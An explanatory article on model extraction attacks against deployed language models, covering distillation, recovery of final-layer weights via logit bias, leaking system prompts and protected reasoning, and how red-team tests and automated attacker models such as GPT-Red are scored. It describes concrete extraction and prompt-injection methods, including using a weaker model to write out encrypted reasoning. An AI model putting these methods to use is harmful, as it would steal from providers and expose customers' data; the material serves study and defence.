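# Testing whether a deployed AI model resists extraction, and what time-limited attack tests can show

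## What can be extracted from a deployed model?

In AI security, extraction means using queries to obtain something that a model's owner meant to keep to itself. The owner is typically a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which spends heavily on training a large language model and then sells access to it while keeping the model on its own servers. Outsiders can send the model questions and read its answers. From the answers alone, they may be able to copy what the model does, work out some of the numbers inside it, or get it to print text that the owner wanted hidden. Developers try to prevent this, and they test their defences by having people or programs attack the model for a limited time. How much such a test can prove depends a good deal on what the attacker is trying to obtain.

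### What a caller sees

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The service picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, a very large set of numbers fixed by training. The developer deploys the model behind an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sends a prompt, the provider's servers compute the answer, and the customer usually pays by the token. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such services as exposing only inputs and outputs through the interface, while keeping the model's architecture and parameters hidden.

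Every caller receives text from the model. Some APIs have also returned the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens, and have let callers make chosen tokens more or less likely by adding a number to their scores, a setting known as logit bias. Some models write out a long working text, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Providers restrict access to this text. OpenAI, for example, gives API users an optional summary but withholds the raw version, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. Protected reasoning is working text that a provider withholds from users in this way.

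The attacker considered here has what the US standards agency NIST (2025) calls query access, the ability to submit queries to a model and receive its predictions. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) makes the stricter assumption that the attacker starts with no knowledge of the parameters and learns only what follows from the pairs of prompt and response. This rules out measuring how long the servers take to reply. Real attackers often start with a little more, since they may have data similar to what the victim (the model under attack) was trained on, or a fair guess at its architecture.

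### Copying the function

An attacker can most directly extract a model's function, meaning how it responds to prompts. The attacker writes prompts, collects the answers of the deployed model (the victim) and trains its own model (the surrogate) on the pairs. Much of the literature calls the surrogate a "student" or "substitute" and the victim a "teacher" or "target". Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and doing so without authorization is adversarial distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that a developer can copy specific skills by choosing which prompts to send and how many, so a firm that wants a better coding model can send mostly coding problems.

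Zhao and colleagues write the attacker's problem as a choice of queries under a cap:

$$Q^* = \arg\max_{|Q| \le B} I(Q; M)$$

Here $M$ is the victim, $B$ is the number of queries the attacker can make, and $I(Q; M)$ is the information that the query set $Q$ yields about the victim. In practice attackers work in rounds. They look at where the surrogate is still unsure or differs from the victim, and they send the next batch of queries there.

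There are many real cases. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had been distilling from OpenAI, and that OpenAI's counsel questioned Musk about this in court. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's judiciary committee, describes campaigns by Chinese AI firms that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic say they detected on their services.

Competitors are the most obvious beneficiaries of extraction. RAND's *Model Extraction* describes training a copycat at a fraction of the original cost, and lists intellectual property, revenue and competitive advantage among the victim's losses. RAND also mentions a noncommercial use, in which an attacker runs a surrogate on their own machines to look for weaknesses safely before trying them on the original.

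Extraction also causes a different kind of harm, to safety, because the copy can gain the original model's abilities without most of its safeguards. In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, OpenAI gives the example of an adversary who distils a model's cyber skills and then uses the copy in attacks that the original would have refused to help with. Part of a deployed model's protection comes from separate programs that screen prompts and answers, and someone who trains a surrogate doesn't have to rebuild those. The attacker may not need to ask for anything forbidden. OpenAI notes that a model trained on many harmless outputs about coding and defensive security may pick up skills that are also useful for attacks. A defender who reads the prompts one at a time could therefore find nothing wrong with any of them.

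### Recovering parameters

An attacker can also try to recover the model's weights. For very simple models this is close to school algebra, because each answer gives an equation in the unknown weights. Zhao and colleagues give a figure of one to four queries per parameter for linear models. The approach dates back to 2016 attacks on prediction services. Large language models are much harder to attack this way, but they are not fully protected.

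The attack by Carlini and colleagues exploits the shape of a language model's last step, which they write as

$$f(p) = \mathrm{softmax}(W \cdot g(p))$$

For a prompt $p$, the earlier layers compute a list of $h$ numbers, $g(p)$. The matrix $W$ converts this list into $l$ scores, called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Here $h$ is far smaller than $l$. In the LLaMA models, for example, $h$ is between 4,096 and 8,192 and $l$ is 32,000, so every list of 32,000 scores that a model can produce is a weighted sum of the same few thousand columns of $W$.

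Suppose an attacker sends random prompts and stacks the returned lists of scores into a matrix. The first $h$ lists will almost certainly be independent of one another, and every later list will be a combination of them, so the number of independent lists gives $h$, the width of the model. Rounding errors blur the cutoff somewhat, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop in the matrix's singular values, which indicate how many independent directions it contains. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose width is public, the count of significant singular values rose with the number of queries until it reached 2,048, the true width, and then stayed there. The singular value decomposition also yields $W$, apart from an unknown $h \times h$ matrix multiplied into it.

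Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned the full list of scores, but several returned log-probabilities for the top few tokens and accepted a logit bias. They could rebuild the list by querying the same prompt with many different biases. With OpenAI's approval, they recovered the full final matrix of its ada and babbage models for under $20 and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They recovered only the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, for under $200, and estimated that recovering the full matrix would cost less than $2,000 in queries. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

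A model's width is worth knowing because it tends to track total size, which companies have treated as a trade secret. Knowing the last layer might help with some later attack, but it is only one layer of many. Earlier methods that recover whole networks rely on features that production language models lack. Carlini and colleagues give several reasons why these methods don't scale, including the attention mechanism, the limited precision of the outputs and the size of the models. An attacker who wants a working copy of a frontier model will do better to train a surrogate.

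### Getting hidden text out

Some of what an owner wants to keep secret is text, either in the model's context or learned in training, that the model could in principle output.

The simplest case is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or business customer places before each conversation and that users don't normally see. A retailer's assistant might have rules for when to grant a refund without a receipt, which would interest both fraudsters and competitors. Training data can also be extracted, because models can memorise passages from it and repeat them. NIST classifies training data extraction as a privacy attack. It can harm people who have never used the model, if their personal details were in the training data.

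Protected reasoning has drawn the most attention in 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports an effort, visible from the first week of July, to make the company's models reproduce their protected reasoning. Raw reasoning shows the approaches a model tried and abandoned and the corrections it made, which makes it richer training material than a bare answer. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, therefore calls it a prime target for adversarial distillation.

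It is less clear how much more a copier gains from a model's exact reasoning than from summaries of it. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy saw the exact reasoning, while the other saw summaries in its place, as an ordinary user does. After a first round of training, the copy with exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. After a further round of reinforcement learning, the results were more mixed. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the advantage persisted when the models could compute for longer on each problem. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the copy with exact reasoning led only at the largest amount of computation tested, and that the other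 copy won with less. This is one internal study by a company with an interest in the answer. It supports the view that hidden reasoning helps a copier, but it also suggests that the visible summaries already give away a good deal.

Hidden reasoning can expose private data too. An AI agent that works through someone's files and messages may write parts of them into its reasoning. Snyk's *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, about a research project led by the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, warns that a weakness in how several providers handled encrypted reasoning allowed large-scale extraction of secrets and personal information from agents' logs. Such extraction harms the provider's customers as well as the provider.

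### Gradual and sudden extraction

These attacks differ in how the attacker's gains build up over time. When an attacker copies a model's function, each answer improves the surrogate a little, and there is no single query at which the theft succeeds. The Frontier Model Forum says that the surrogate's abilities depend in part on how many outputs the attacker obtains and how much computation is available for training. If the provider cuts the attacker off halfway, the attacker still has a surrogate, though a worse one than planned.

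An attacker can fail a thousand times to extract a system prompt, learning nothing except perhaps something about how the defence behaves, and then get the whole text on the next attempt. Because this kind of one-off extraction has a clear moment of success, it is natural to count attempts and report an attack success rate, the share that met a stated criterion. The extraction also can't be undone. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI fixed a flaw in October 2026 that had let security researchers read raw reasoning. Such a fix prevents further reading but doesn't recover anything already copied.

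The distinction affects which defences are useful. If a provider halves the number of queries an account may send, an attacker building a surrogate model needs twice the time or twice as many accounts, but the cap hardly affects an attacker who succeeds on the tenth attempt.

Some attacks combine a one-off success with gradual accumulation. The attack on the final layer needs a steady supply of queries, but on Pythia-1.4B it could not identify the model's width with fewer than 2,048 queries and could with slightly more. Protected reasoning is the most important case in practice. Once an attacker finds a way to make the model reveal one piece of reasoning, they can use the method on a hundred thousand prompts and train a surrogate on the results. A low success rate per attempt therefore doesn't rule out a good surrogate, because its quality also depends on how many attempts the attacker can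 make.

### What falls outside

An intruder who breaks into a provider's servers and copies the weight file gets an exact copy of the model without sending it a prompt. The defences against this are the same ones that protect any valuable file, and NIST leaves attacks on the hosting platform to traditional cybersecurity. CNAS likewise lists industrial espionage separately from adversarial distillation. The campaign that OpenAI described in September relied on queries instead of a break-in. OpenAI says that the operators manipulated their interactions with the model, and did not break the company's encryption or compromise a database.

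Authorized distillation is harder to distinguish from adversarial distillation, because both use the same technique. Developers distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. CNAS gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator, and notes that OpenAI offers distillation tools to enterprise customers. Distillation is adversarial when it is done without permission. Toner explains that the American companies judged the Chinese firms' use to be a breach of their terms of service because its purpose was to train competing models. Interconnects objects that distillation is standard across the industry and that doing it through closed APIs has always been a grey area, and adds that the Olmo models from the research institute Ai2 draw on a mix of open and closed models. The objection is a reasonable point about norms. It also points to a difficulty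 in detecting extraction, since the Frontier Model Forum concedes that every method on its list has benign uses.

### Budgets and time limits

Whatever the target, the attack budget is all the queries, hours, money, accounts, computation and expertise an attacker may use. An attacker can use more of one to save on another. Carlini and colleagues, for example, count an attack's tokens and queries separately. The tokens determine how much the attack costs, and the queries determine how long it takes when the provider limits the query rate. They note that some attacks finish faster but cost more.

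Attackers show their skill mostly by adapting. In an adaptive attack, they design or adjust their method in response to the particular defence they face. For example, an attacker who notices that a filter catches one kind of request changes the request. Replaying a fixed list of old prompts gives much weaker evidence about a defence than adaptive attacks do.

Developers who attack their own models also have limited budgets, and they generally run time-bounded tests, which stop at a limit fixed in advance, such as forty hours or ten thousand queries. An outside attacker may continue past that limit.

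## How is the success of an extraction attack measured?

When a time-limited test ends, the testers have to quantify what the attacker obtained. If the attacker trained a surrogate model, they can measure how well it performs the task or how closely its behavior matches the victim model's, and these two scores can differ considerably. Hidden text needs a different kind of score. Interpreting any of these scores also requires knowing what resources the attack used and what the attacker had at the start.

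### Accuracy, fidelity and equivalence

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, set out definitions that researchers still use. They worked with classifiers, which are models that sort inputs such as photographs into a fixed set of classes. A classifier computes a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability counts as its answer. Write $O$ for the victim and $\hat{O}$ for the surrogate. Task accuracy is the chance that the surrogate answers correctly:

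$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D_A}\left[\arg\max \hat{O}(x) = y\right]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct class, and $D_A$ is the mix of cases in the task. The formula doesn't include the victim, so a surrogate can score higher than the model it was copied from. For language models, the equivalent measure is capability, meaning the surrogate's performance on tasks with known answers.

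Fidelity compares the surrogate with the victim and ignores the correct answer:

$$\text{fidelity} = \Pr_{x\sim D_F}\left[\arg\max \hat{O}(x) = \arg\max O(x)\right]$$

The strictest goal is functional equivalence, which requires the same output on every possible input:

$$\hat{O}(x) = O(x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

Functional equivalence doesn't require identical weights. In many networks, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving those coming out doesn't change the network's outputs. An attacker can't tell such versions apart using queries alone, so equivalence is the most they could achieve that way.

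A firm that wants a cheap product needs an accurate copy, preferably without the victim model's mistakes. An attacker who wants to practice attacks on a private copy needs it to reproduce those mistakes, because a weakness found in the copy is useful only if the victim model shares it.

A small example shows how far the two scores can separate. Suppose a victim sorts emails into spam and legitimate mail and gets 90 of every 100 right, while a surrogate gets 88 right. With only two classes, two models that are both wrong about an email have given the same answer. They disagree only where exactly one of them is wrong. The victim makes 10 errors and the surrogate makes 12. If the surrogate repeats all ten of the victim's errors and adds two of its own, they disagree on 2 emails and fidelity is 98%. If they share no errors, they disagree on 22 and fidelity is 78%. With $b$ shared errors, the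 agreement per 100 emails is

$$100 - (10 + 12 - 2b) = 78 + 2b$$

If the surrogate's errors were independent of the victim's, the two would share 1.2 errors on average and fidelity would be just over 80%. An attacker could expect that fidelity here from training a decent spam filter without ever querying the victim, so it would not by itself show that the surrogate was a substantial copy.

Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, recommend reporting both scores along with the victim's own accuracy, since a surrogate's 85% is hard to interpret without knowing whether the victim gets 86% or 99%. They reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found no measure that all of them reported. Some papers also give a third score, transferability, which is the share of inputs designed to fool the surrogate that also fool the victim. Transferability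 scores are hard to compare between papers because they rise with the amount of distortion allowed in the inputs, and that limit ranged from 0.01 in one paper to 0.9 in another.

### Which inputs to test on

In the formula for fidelity, $D_F$ is the set of inputs on which the testers choose to compare the two models, and their choice can change the result considerably. Jagielski and colleagues showed this with a classifier for small pictures of clothing. They gave the attacker the full details of the victim's training set-up, which is an unrealistic advantage, so the models differed only because of chance factors such as the starting weights and the order of the training data. The resulting models agreed with the victim on 93.4% of ordinary test pictures, 67.1% of pictures altered slightly to mislead the victim, and 60.2% of random noise images. When the attacker also copied the victim's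 random choices, leaving only small irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic, agreement rose only to 93.7%, 73.6% and 65.7%, respectively.

So one could fairly describe the same surrogate as a 93% copy or a 60% copy. The first figure is useful to someone who will only show it pictures of clothing, while the second group of pictures matters more to someone looking for inputs that fool the victim. The experiment also shows that training on a victim's answers can produce only a copy that falls well short of equivalence, at least for this kind of model.

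Ordinary test data can also miss parts of the victim entirely. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews attacks that exploit the explanations some services attach to their predictions. It gives the example of decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. A surrogate may match the victim on all the usual inputs and still lack branches that those inputs never reach. If an attacker claims to have recovered the whole function, the review recommends that the comparison include points drawn evenly from the whole input space.

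Even that can't establish equivalence. Jagielski and colleagues describe networks that behave unusually on a fraction of inputs too small for sampling to find in practice. They also show that checking two networks for equivalence is computationally intractable in general, even with both sets of weights.

With language models, testers also need a rule for when two texts count as matching, because two answers can differ in every word and mean the same thing. They might compare final answers, compare the probabilities of the next token, or ask a person or another model to judge. A rule based on tone and layout can score a poor copy as a close one. Oliynyk and colleagues cite work in which researchers fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers, and the copies picked up its style but were clearly worse at getting facts right.

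The test should also match what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants only part of a model's behaviour can get it with fewer queries. In one experiment that Oliynyk and colleagues describe, surrogates trained to copy a victim on some of its classes scored higher than those trained on all of them, for the same number of queries. A developer worried about losing its model's cyber skills would learn little from an average score over unrelated tasks, such as recipes, poems and tax questions.

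### Counting successes against hidden text

For hidden text, testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. The result depends heavily on how they define an attempt and a success. In an invented test, testers try to get a model to reveal its protected reasoning on 40 problems. They hold five conversations about each problem and send ten messages in each, for a total of 200 conversations and 2,000 messages. In 30 conversations, one reply reveals at least a recognisable fragment of the reasoning. In 12 of those 30, the reply is at least a full paraphrase, and in 4 it is the complete text, word for word. The successes cluster on certain problems.

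| What counts as success | Per message | Per conversation | Per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a fragment | 30 of 2,000 (1.5%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| At least a full paraphrase | 12 of 2,000 (0.6%) | 12 of 200 (6%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| The complete text, verbatim | 4 of 2,000 (0.2%) | 4 of 200 (2%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |

The success rate can be 0.2% or 45%, depending on how success is measured, and both figures can be accurate. Readers told only that "the attack succeeded 2% of the time" can't tell whether the model occasionally leaks a sentence or leaks whole traces.

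The right criterion depends on the harm. Only the exact characters count if the hidden text contains a password, but a faithful paraphrase may be nearly as useful as the original to an attacker who wants training material. The proportion of text recovered can also be a poor measure of harm. An attacker who gets 95% of a shop assistant's system prompt, all of it boilerplate about politeness, has learned less than one who gets only the line on refunds without a receipt. Oksuz and colleagues make a similar point about attacks that reconstruct private records. A blurry reconstruction of a face may still identify the person, while a reconstructed photograph can score well on similarity just because its background is right.

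They also recommend reporting such results as an improvement over what the attacker could have guessed without the attack. The same advice makes sense for protected reasoning. A plausible paraphrase of how a model solved a school algebra problem is weak evidence of extraction, since most solutions look alike. Models can also invent a convincing system prompt when asked for theirs. A developer can check the output against the real text, but an outside tester often can't, and may count an invented prompt as a success.

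An average success rate can hide serious cases. Oksuz and colleagues discuss membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. Suppose half the records were in the training data, and the attack determines membership with certainty for 1% of all records and guesses on the rest. It is right about 50.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, yet the people in that 1% have no protection. For hidden text, the equivalent precaution is to report which problems or documents leaked as well as the overall rate.

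### What the attack cost

An attack that works in a laboratory may need more queries than any provider would allow. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore distinguish the number of queries an attack needs from the query budget, which is the number an attacker can make. An attack is practical only if the queries it needs fit within the budget. The number needed depends on the attack, for instance on how much data the surrogate needs before it stops improving. The budget depends on outside constraints such as the provider's limits, the attacker's money and any monitoring that cuts off suspicious customers.

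Published attacks often use more queries than deployed systems allow. Oliynyk and colleagues found that most experiments on image classifiers used between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, and that attacks using only synthetic images usually needed millions. They compare this with a survey of deployed AI systems, in which outsiders could not query most systems at all, and some systems allowed fewer than 1,000 queries or even fewer than 100. But unlimited access was the second most common answer in that survey, and a company that sells a language model by the token is closer to that case. Its customers legitimately send enormous numbers of queries, so an attacker is limited more by money and the need to go unnoticed than by a fixed cap.

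Papers also use "query budget" confusingly, to mean however many queries the researchers happened to send. Some counts leave out the queries an attacker uses to have the victim model label a second set of data for checking the surrogate's progress. Oliynyk and colleagues want those queries included in the total.

Queries also differ in how much information they return. The explanations that Oksuz and colleagues study include gradients, lists of numbers showing how the model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. In one experiment they cite, an attacker copying a classifier of handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy with 10 queries that returned gradients, but needed 1,000 when the service returned only the class. A language model's answer to one prompt may be a single word or a long program. The reviewers recommend reporting the number of requests the attacker sent,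 the size and precision of the responses, and, where measurable, the computation the provider used.

Attacks can be compared by how much money they cost, but the reported figures cover only part of the cost. Researchers who attacked commercial services have reported what they paid for queries. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that this leaves out the cost of training the surrogate and of searching for a design and settings that work. It is also unclear what to compare the total with, since there is no settled way to estimate the cost of building the victim model from scratch.

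Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, propose a simple test of whether the theft is worth the trouble. Stealing pays if

$$n_a\,(p_a + c_a) < n\,(p + c)$$

The right side is the cost to the victim's developer of collecting $n$ examples at $c$ each and paying $p$ for each label. The left side is the attacker's equivalent, with the price of a query in place of the price of a label. Their example is CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, which they estimate would cost $2,400 to label through Amazon's service. An attack that sends 20 million synthetic images saves money only if each query costs less than $0.00012. An attacker who already has 3,000 suitable photographs, and sends only those, could pay up to $0.80 per query, but would get a worse copy. In the study's results, a surrogate trained on 10% of the victim's training data,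 twice that attacker's share, was right 79.21% of the time, compared with 95.54% for the victim.

### What the attacker already has

The 3,000 photographs matter because they resemble the victim model's training data. Shafran and colleagues argue that access to such data affects the outcome more than how well the attacker chooses queries, and that earlier studies tended to obscure this by changing both at once.

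To separate the two, they began with a baseline attacker who holds a random share of the victim's real training inputs and queries the victim only with those. Other attackers started with the same share and added different material until their total number of queries equalled the size of the training set. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the extra material was random noise, photographs of house numbers, or photographs from a related collection. Another attacker trained a generator to produce images on which the surrogate and victim disagreed, and could send 20 million of them. The researchers ran a parallel experiment on BERT, a small language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In that experiment, the extra queries were random letters, random words or sentences from Wikipedia.

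The extra queries helped a great deal when the attackers held little real data. An attacker with 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set improved by up to 50%. With half the training set, the baseline attacker already reached 92.09%, close to the victim, and the best source of extra queries added at most 1.4%. The pattern was similar on the language task, where the baseline attacker reached 81.94% with half the data and the victim reached 83.64%.

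The researchers then modified the victim so that attackers could learn nothing from its answers to unfamiliar inputs. When the victim's confidence in an answer was low, a second component replaced the answer with a false but consistent one. The performance of attackers who depended on unfamiliar queries fell towards the baseline, and sometimes below it, because they were learning things that weren't true of the victim. The effect was weaker for the random words and the Wikipedia sentences, which resembled the real data closely enough that the victim often answered them properly.

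The last comparison used surrogates trained on the same inputs with three kinds of label: the victim's full probabilities, its top answer only, and the correct labels from the original data set. All three performed about equally well. An attacker with enough suitable data needed the victim only for labels, which human annotators could sometimes supply for less money.

Shafran and colleagues conclude that people often exaggerate the practical threat from extraction, which seems fair for the classifiers they tested but doesn't carry over easily to today's large language models. A person can label a photograph for a few cents, but a worked solution to a difficult programming problem is expensive to obtain from anyone. The problems are often freely available, so an attacker who needs only the solutions, which serve as the labels, may be getting the expensive part. The lesson about prior data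 applies better to language models. A test in which the attackers start with nothing can make a model look much harder to copy than it would be for a competitor with a large collection of relevant prompts and a good model of its own.

Differences in attackers' prior knowledge also make published scores hard to compare. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted the 47 papers they examined by the data available to the attacker, the kind of output the victim returned and whether the attacker knew its architecture. They consider a comparison fair only within one of the 24 resulting combinations. A quarter of these combinations had no papers, and none had more than 11.

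### Scores over the course of an attack

Most papers and test reports give one score at one budget, such as a fidelity of 85% after 10,000 queries. That figure doesn't show whether the surrogate had stopped improving after 2,000 queries or was still gaining quickly when the test ended. Oksuz and colleagues recommend an "anytime fidelity curve", which plots the surrogate's fidelity against the number of queries. Testers stop at several points, train a surrogate on the answers collected up to then, and score each surrogate on the same inputs. This takes more computation than a single score but no additional queries. The reviewers ask testers to use the curve to find both the surrogate's fidelity at a given budget and the number of queries needed to reach a given fidelity.

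Jagielski and colleagues published enough results to draw a rough curve of this kind. Two attackers copied the same CIFAR-10 classifier, and both had all the training photographs but not their labels. One trained its copy only on the photographs it had sent to the classifier for labelling. The other used MixMatch, a method that also trains on unlabelled photographs by predicting their labels.

| Queries | Fidelity, labelled photographs only | Fidelity, MixMatch |
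|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53.61% | 88.79% |
| 1,000 | 73.96% | 91.39% |
| 4,000 | 87.37% | 93.99% |

MixMatch leads the simpler method by 35 points at 250 queries and by under 7 at 4,000. It did better with 250 queries than the simpler method did with 4,000, sixteen times as many. A developer who tested only the simpler attack, with at most 250 queries, would have badly underestimated how easily the model could be copied. Each curve describes one attack on one victim model, and a better attacker may score well above it.

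Curves for two different victims can also cross. Imagine that provider A answers familiar questions in full but gives consistently false answers to strange ones. A surrogate of A's model improves quickly and then levels off as the attacker runs out of familiar questions. Provider B gives only very short answers, all of them honest, so each teaches the attacker little but the learning continues. Invented figures for the two might look like this:

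| Queries | Fidelity of a copy of A | Fidelity of a copy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 74% | 85% |
| 1,000,000 | 75% | 94% |

B's model looks safer by 18 points in a test that stops at 10,000 queries, but A's looks safer by 11 in one that stops at 100,000. The comparison also depends on the attacker's needs, since someone satisfied with 65% reaches it sooner against A, while someone who needs 85% can only get it from B. Testers who stopped at 10,000 queries could have seen a hint of the reversal by drawing the curve, because the copy of B gained 20 points between 1,000 and 10,000 queries and the copy of A gained 13.

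## How do developers and security teams run extraction tests?

Before an extraction test starts, testers have to decide what the attacker is after, what the attacker may use, and when the attack stops. OpenAI published the results of one such test on 20 November 2026. Automated attackers tried to recover protected reasoning from GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November with stronger safeguards. The results below come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026).

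| What the attacker tried to recover | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The percentages are average attack success rates, pooled over six attacker models. The improvement is very large, but how much readers can infer from it about a determined outsider depends on choices OpenAI made at each step of the test.

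### What counts as a failure

A test needs a named asset, because nobody can score an attack on "the model" in general. OpenAI named two assets, the model's reasoning from earlier requests and its reasoning on the current one. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that OpenAI encrypts the reasoning and hands it to the customer's program, which sends the encrypted block back with each later request. An attacker therefore holds an encrypted copy of the earlier reasoning and can try different ways of getting a model to read it out. The attacker has no such copy for the current request, and so has to get the model to reveal its reasoning while it answers.

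The testers also need to set a failure threshold by deciding what a reply must contain to count as a recovery and how many recoveries they will accept. It's best to write both down in advance, since a team that has just spent a month on a defence may be inclined to dismiss a leaked paragraph as trivial. 日本時事新聞, Asianet Newsable, OKDIARIO and the Chinese technology site IT之家 (in *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*) reported on OpenAI's test, but none of their reports gives the criterion for a recovery or the number of recoveries allowed.

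An OpenAI experiment with two student models, one trained on exact reasoning and the other on summaries, gives some idea of where to set the threshold. 日本時事新聞 reports that after reinforcement learning, and with the largest allowance of about 520,000 tokens per problem, the student trained on exact reasoning scored 36.0% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known software flaws. The student trained on summaries scored 26.2%. On SEC-bench Pro, another security benchmark, they scored 38.4% and 30.6%. With an allowance of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench, by 18.0% to 13.6%.

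Those scores compare two kinds of training material, so they don't show how many leaked traces should worry a developer. To find out, the developer could train more students, each with exact reasoning for a different share of the problems, and see at what share their scores begin to exceed those of the student trained on summaries. The pass mark could then be a number of leaked traces per campaign, which reflects the harm more closely than a percentage of attempts.

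A model's hidden reasoning can also leak in forms that a simple comparison with the hidden text would miss. The Frontier Model Forum lists three ways to extract it. An attacker can ask for the reasoning along with the answer, submit a chain of reasoning for the model to criticise and improve, or ask the model to grade some work and explain its grading in full. In the last two cases, the attacker may never see a sentence of the hidden text but still collects good training material. To test for these leaks, a team has to train a surrogate model on the replies and measure the surrogate's capability.

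### What the attacker knows and can reach

OpenAI gave its attacker models only the information that an outside user would have, which IT之家 calls a black-box test. A real attacker would have the same information on the first day.

Real attackers learn as they go, some of them systematically. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes distillers who run their own quality checks to detect a provider's countermeasures. Security engineers have long preferred to assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, because a defence that works only while it is secret may fail once somebody leaves the company or works out the rules by trial and error. A developer can test for this by running the attack twice, once with attackers who know only what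 an outsider would and once with attackers who have a description of the defences. If the informed attackers do much better, the defence depends heavily on secrecy.

Testers must also decide which models and settings to test. According to Tom's Hardware, the outside researchers who reported weaknesses to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the summer of 2026 had fed a frontier model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same provider, which wrote it out in plain text. A test of the frontier model alone would have missed this. OpenAI also said it still had to make sure its partners' servers gave its models the same protections as its own servers, so a test of OpenAI's own service doesn't show whether the same model is protected elsewhere.

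Changing one setting can change a test's result considerably. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports tests by the network equipment company Cisco on 15 commercial models. Cisco tested jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's safety training, rather than extraction. Turning on the reasoning mode of one model, Grok 4.1 Fast, cut the success rate of multi-message attacks by more than 40 percentage points. An extraction test run only on the more resistant setting would give little evidence of how well the model resists customers who can choose the other one.

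### Scripts, people and attacker models

The simplest attacker is a script that sends a fixed list of prompts. It costs little to run, and a team can repeat it exactly after every change to the model, but the list quickly becomes outdated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, includes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. The earlier models did worse on these prompts, which OpenAI says was to be expected. The comparison favours the newer model because nobody had tailored the prompts to its weaknesses.

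Human testers can drop an approach that isn't working and try something unrelated, but they're slow and expensive, and many organisations don't have any. VentureBeat cites a Gartner survey in which 73% of organisations recognised the importance of a dedicated red team (staff who attack their own employer's systems), but only 28% had one.

One way to run an extraction test is to use a second language model as the attacker. The developer gives the attacker model a goal, such as recovering the reasoning behind a particular answer. The attacker model sends a message to the model being tested and uses the reply to write the next message. A separate program or model scores each reply by comparing it with the original hidden text. The loop can run thousands of times without human involvement.

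OpenAI announced an attacker model called GPT-Red in July 2026. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, the researchers started with a language model with no training in hacking and set it against several other models in repeated rounds. Training rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks and the other models for resisting them, so both sides improved. The rounds took place in simulated settings such as web browsing, email, calendars and code editing. Most of the work concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI system will read. When GPT-Red found an attack that worked, it tried many variations to find the most effective one for each setting.

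To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI reran a 2025 experiment in which human testers had looked for weaknesses in an early version of GPT-5. GPT-Red found more effective attacks than they had. It also produced a type of attack that OpenAI's researchers had not seen before, which plants a false entry in another model's working notes so that the model treats it as already checked. After the article came out, an unconnected team told the magazine that they had developed a very similar attack for a hackathon at around the same time.

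GPT-Red has weaknesses that matter for extraction. It isn't good at attacks that take a back-and-forth conversation, which human attackers handle easily, and it makes poor use of images. A test of hidden reasoning that relied on GPT-Red alone could miss an attack that builds up over many friendly messages. OpenAI says that people still find attacks GPT-Red misses, and one of OpenAI's methods is to have GPT-Red generate variations of an attack that a person invented. OpenAI's announcement describes the system as a tool to use alongside human and third-party testers. The news reports on the November test don't identify the six attacker models, so it is unclear whether GPT-Red was one of them.

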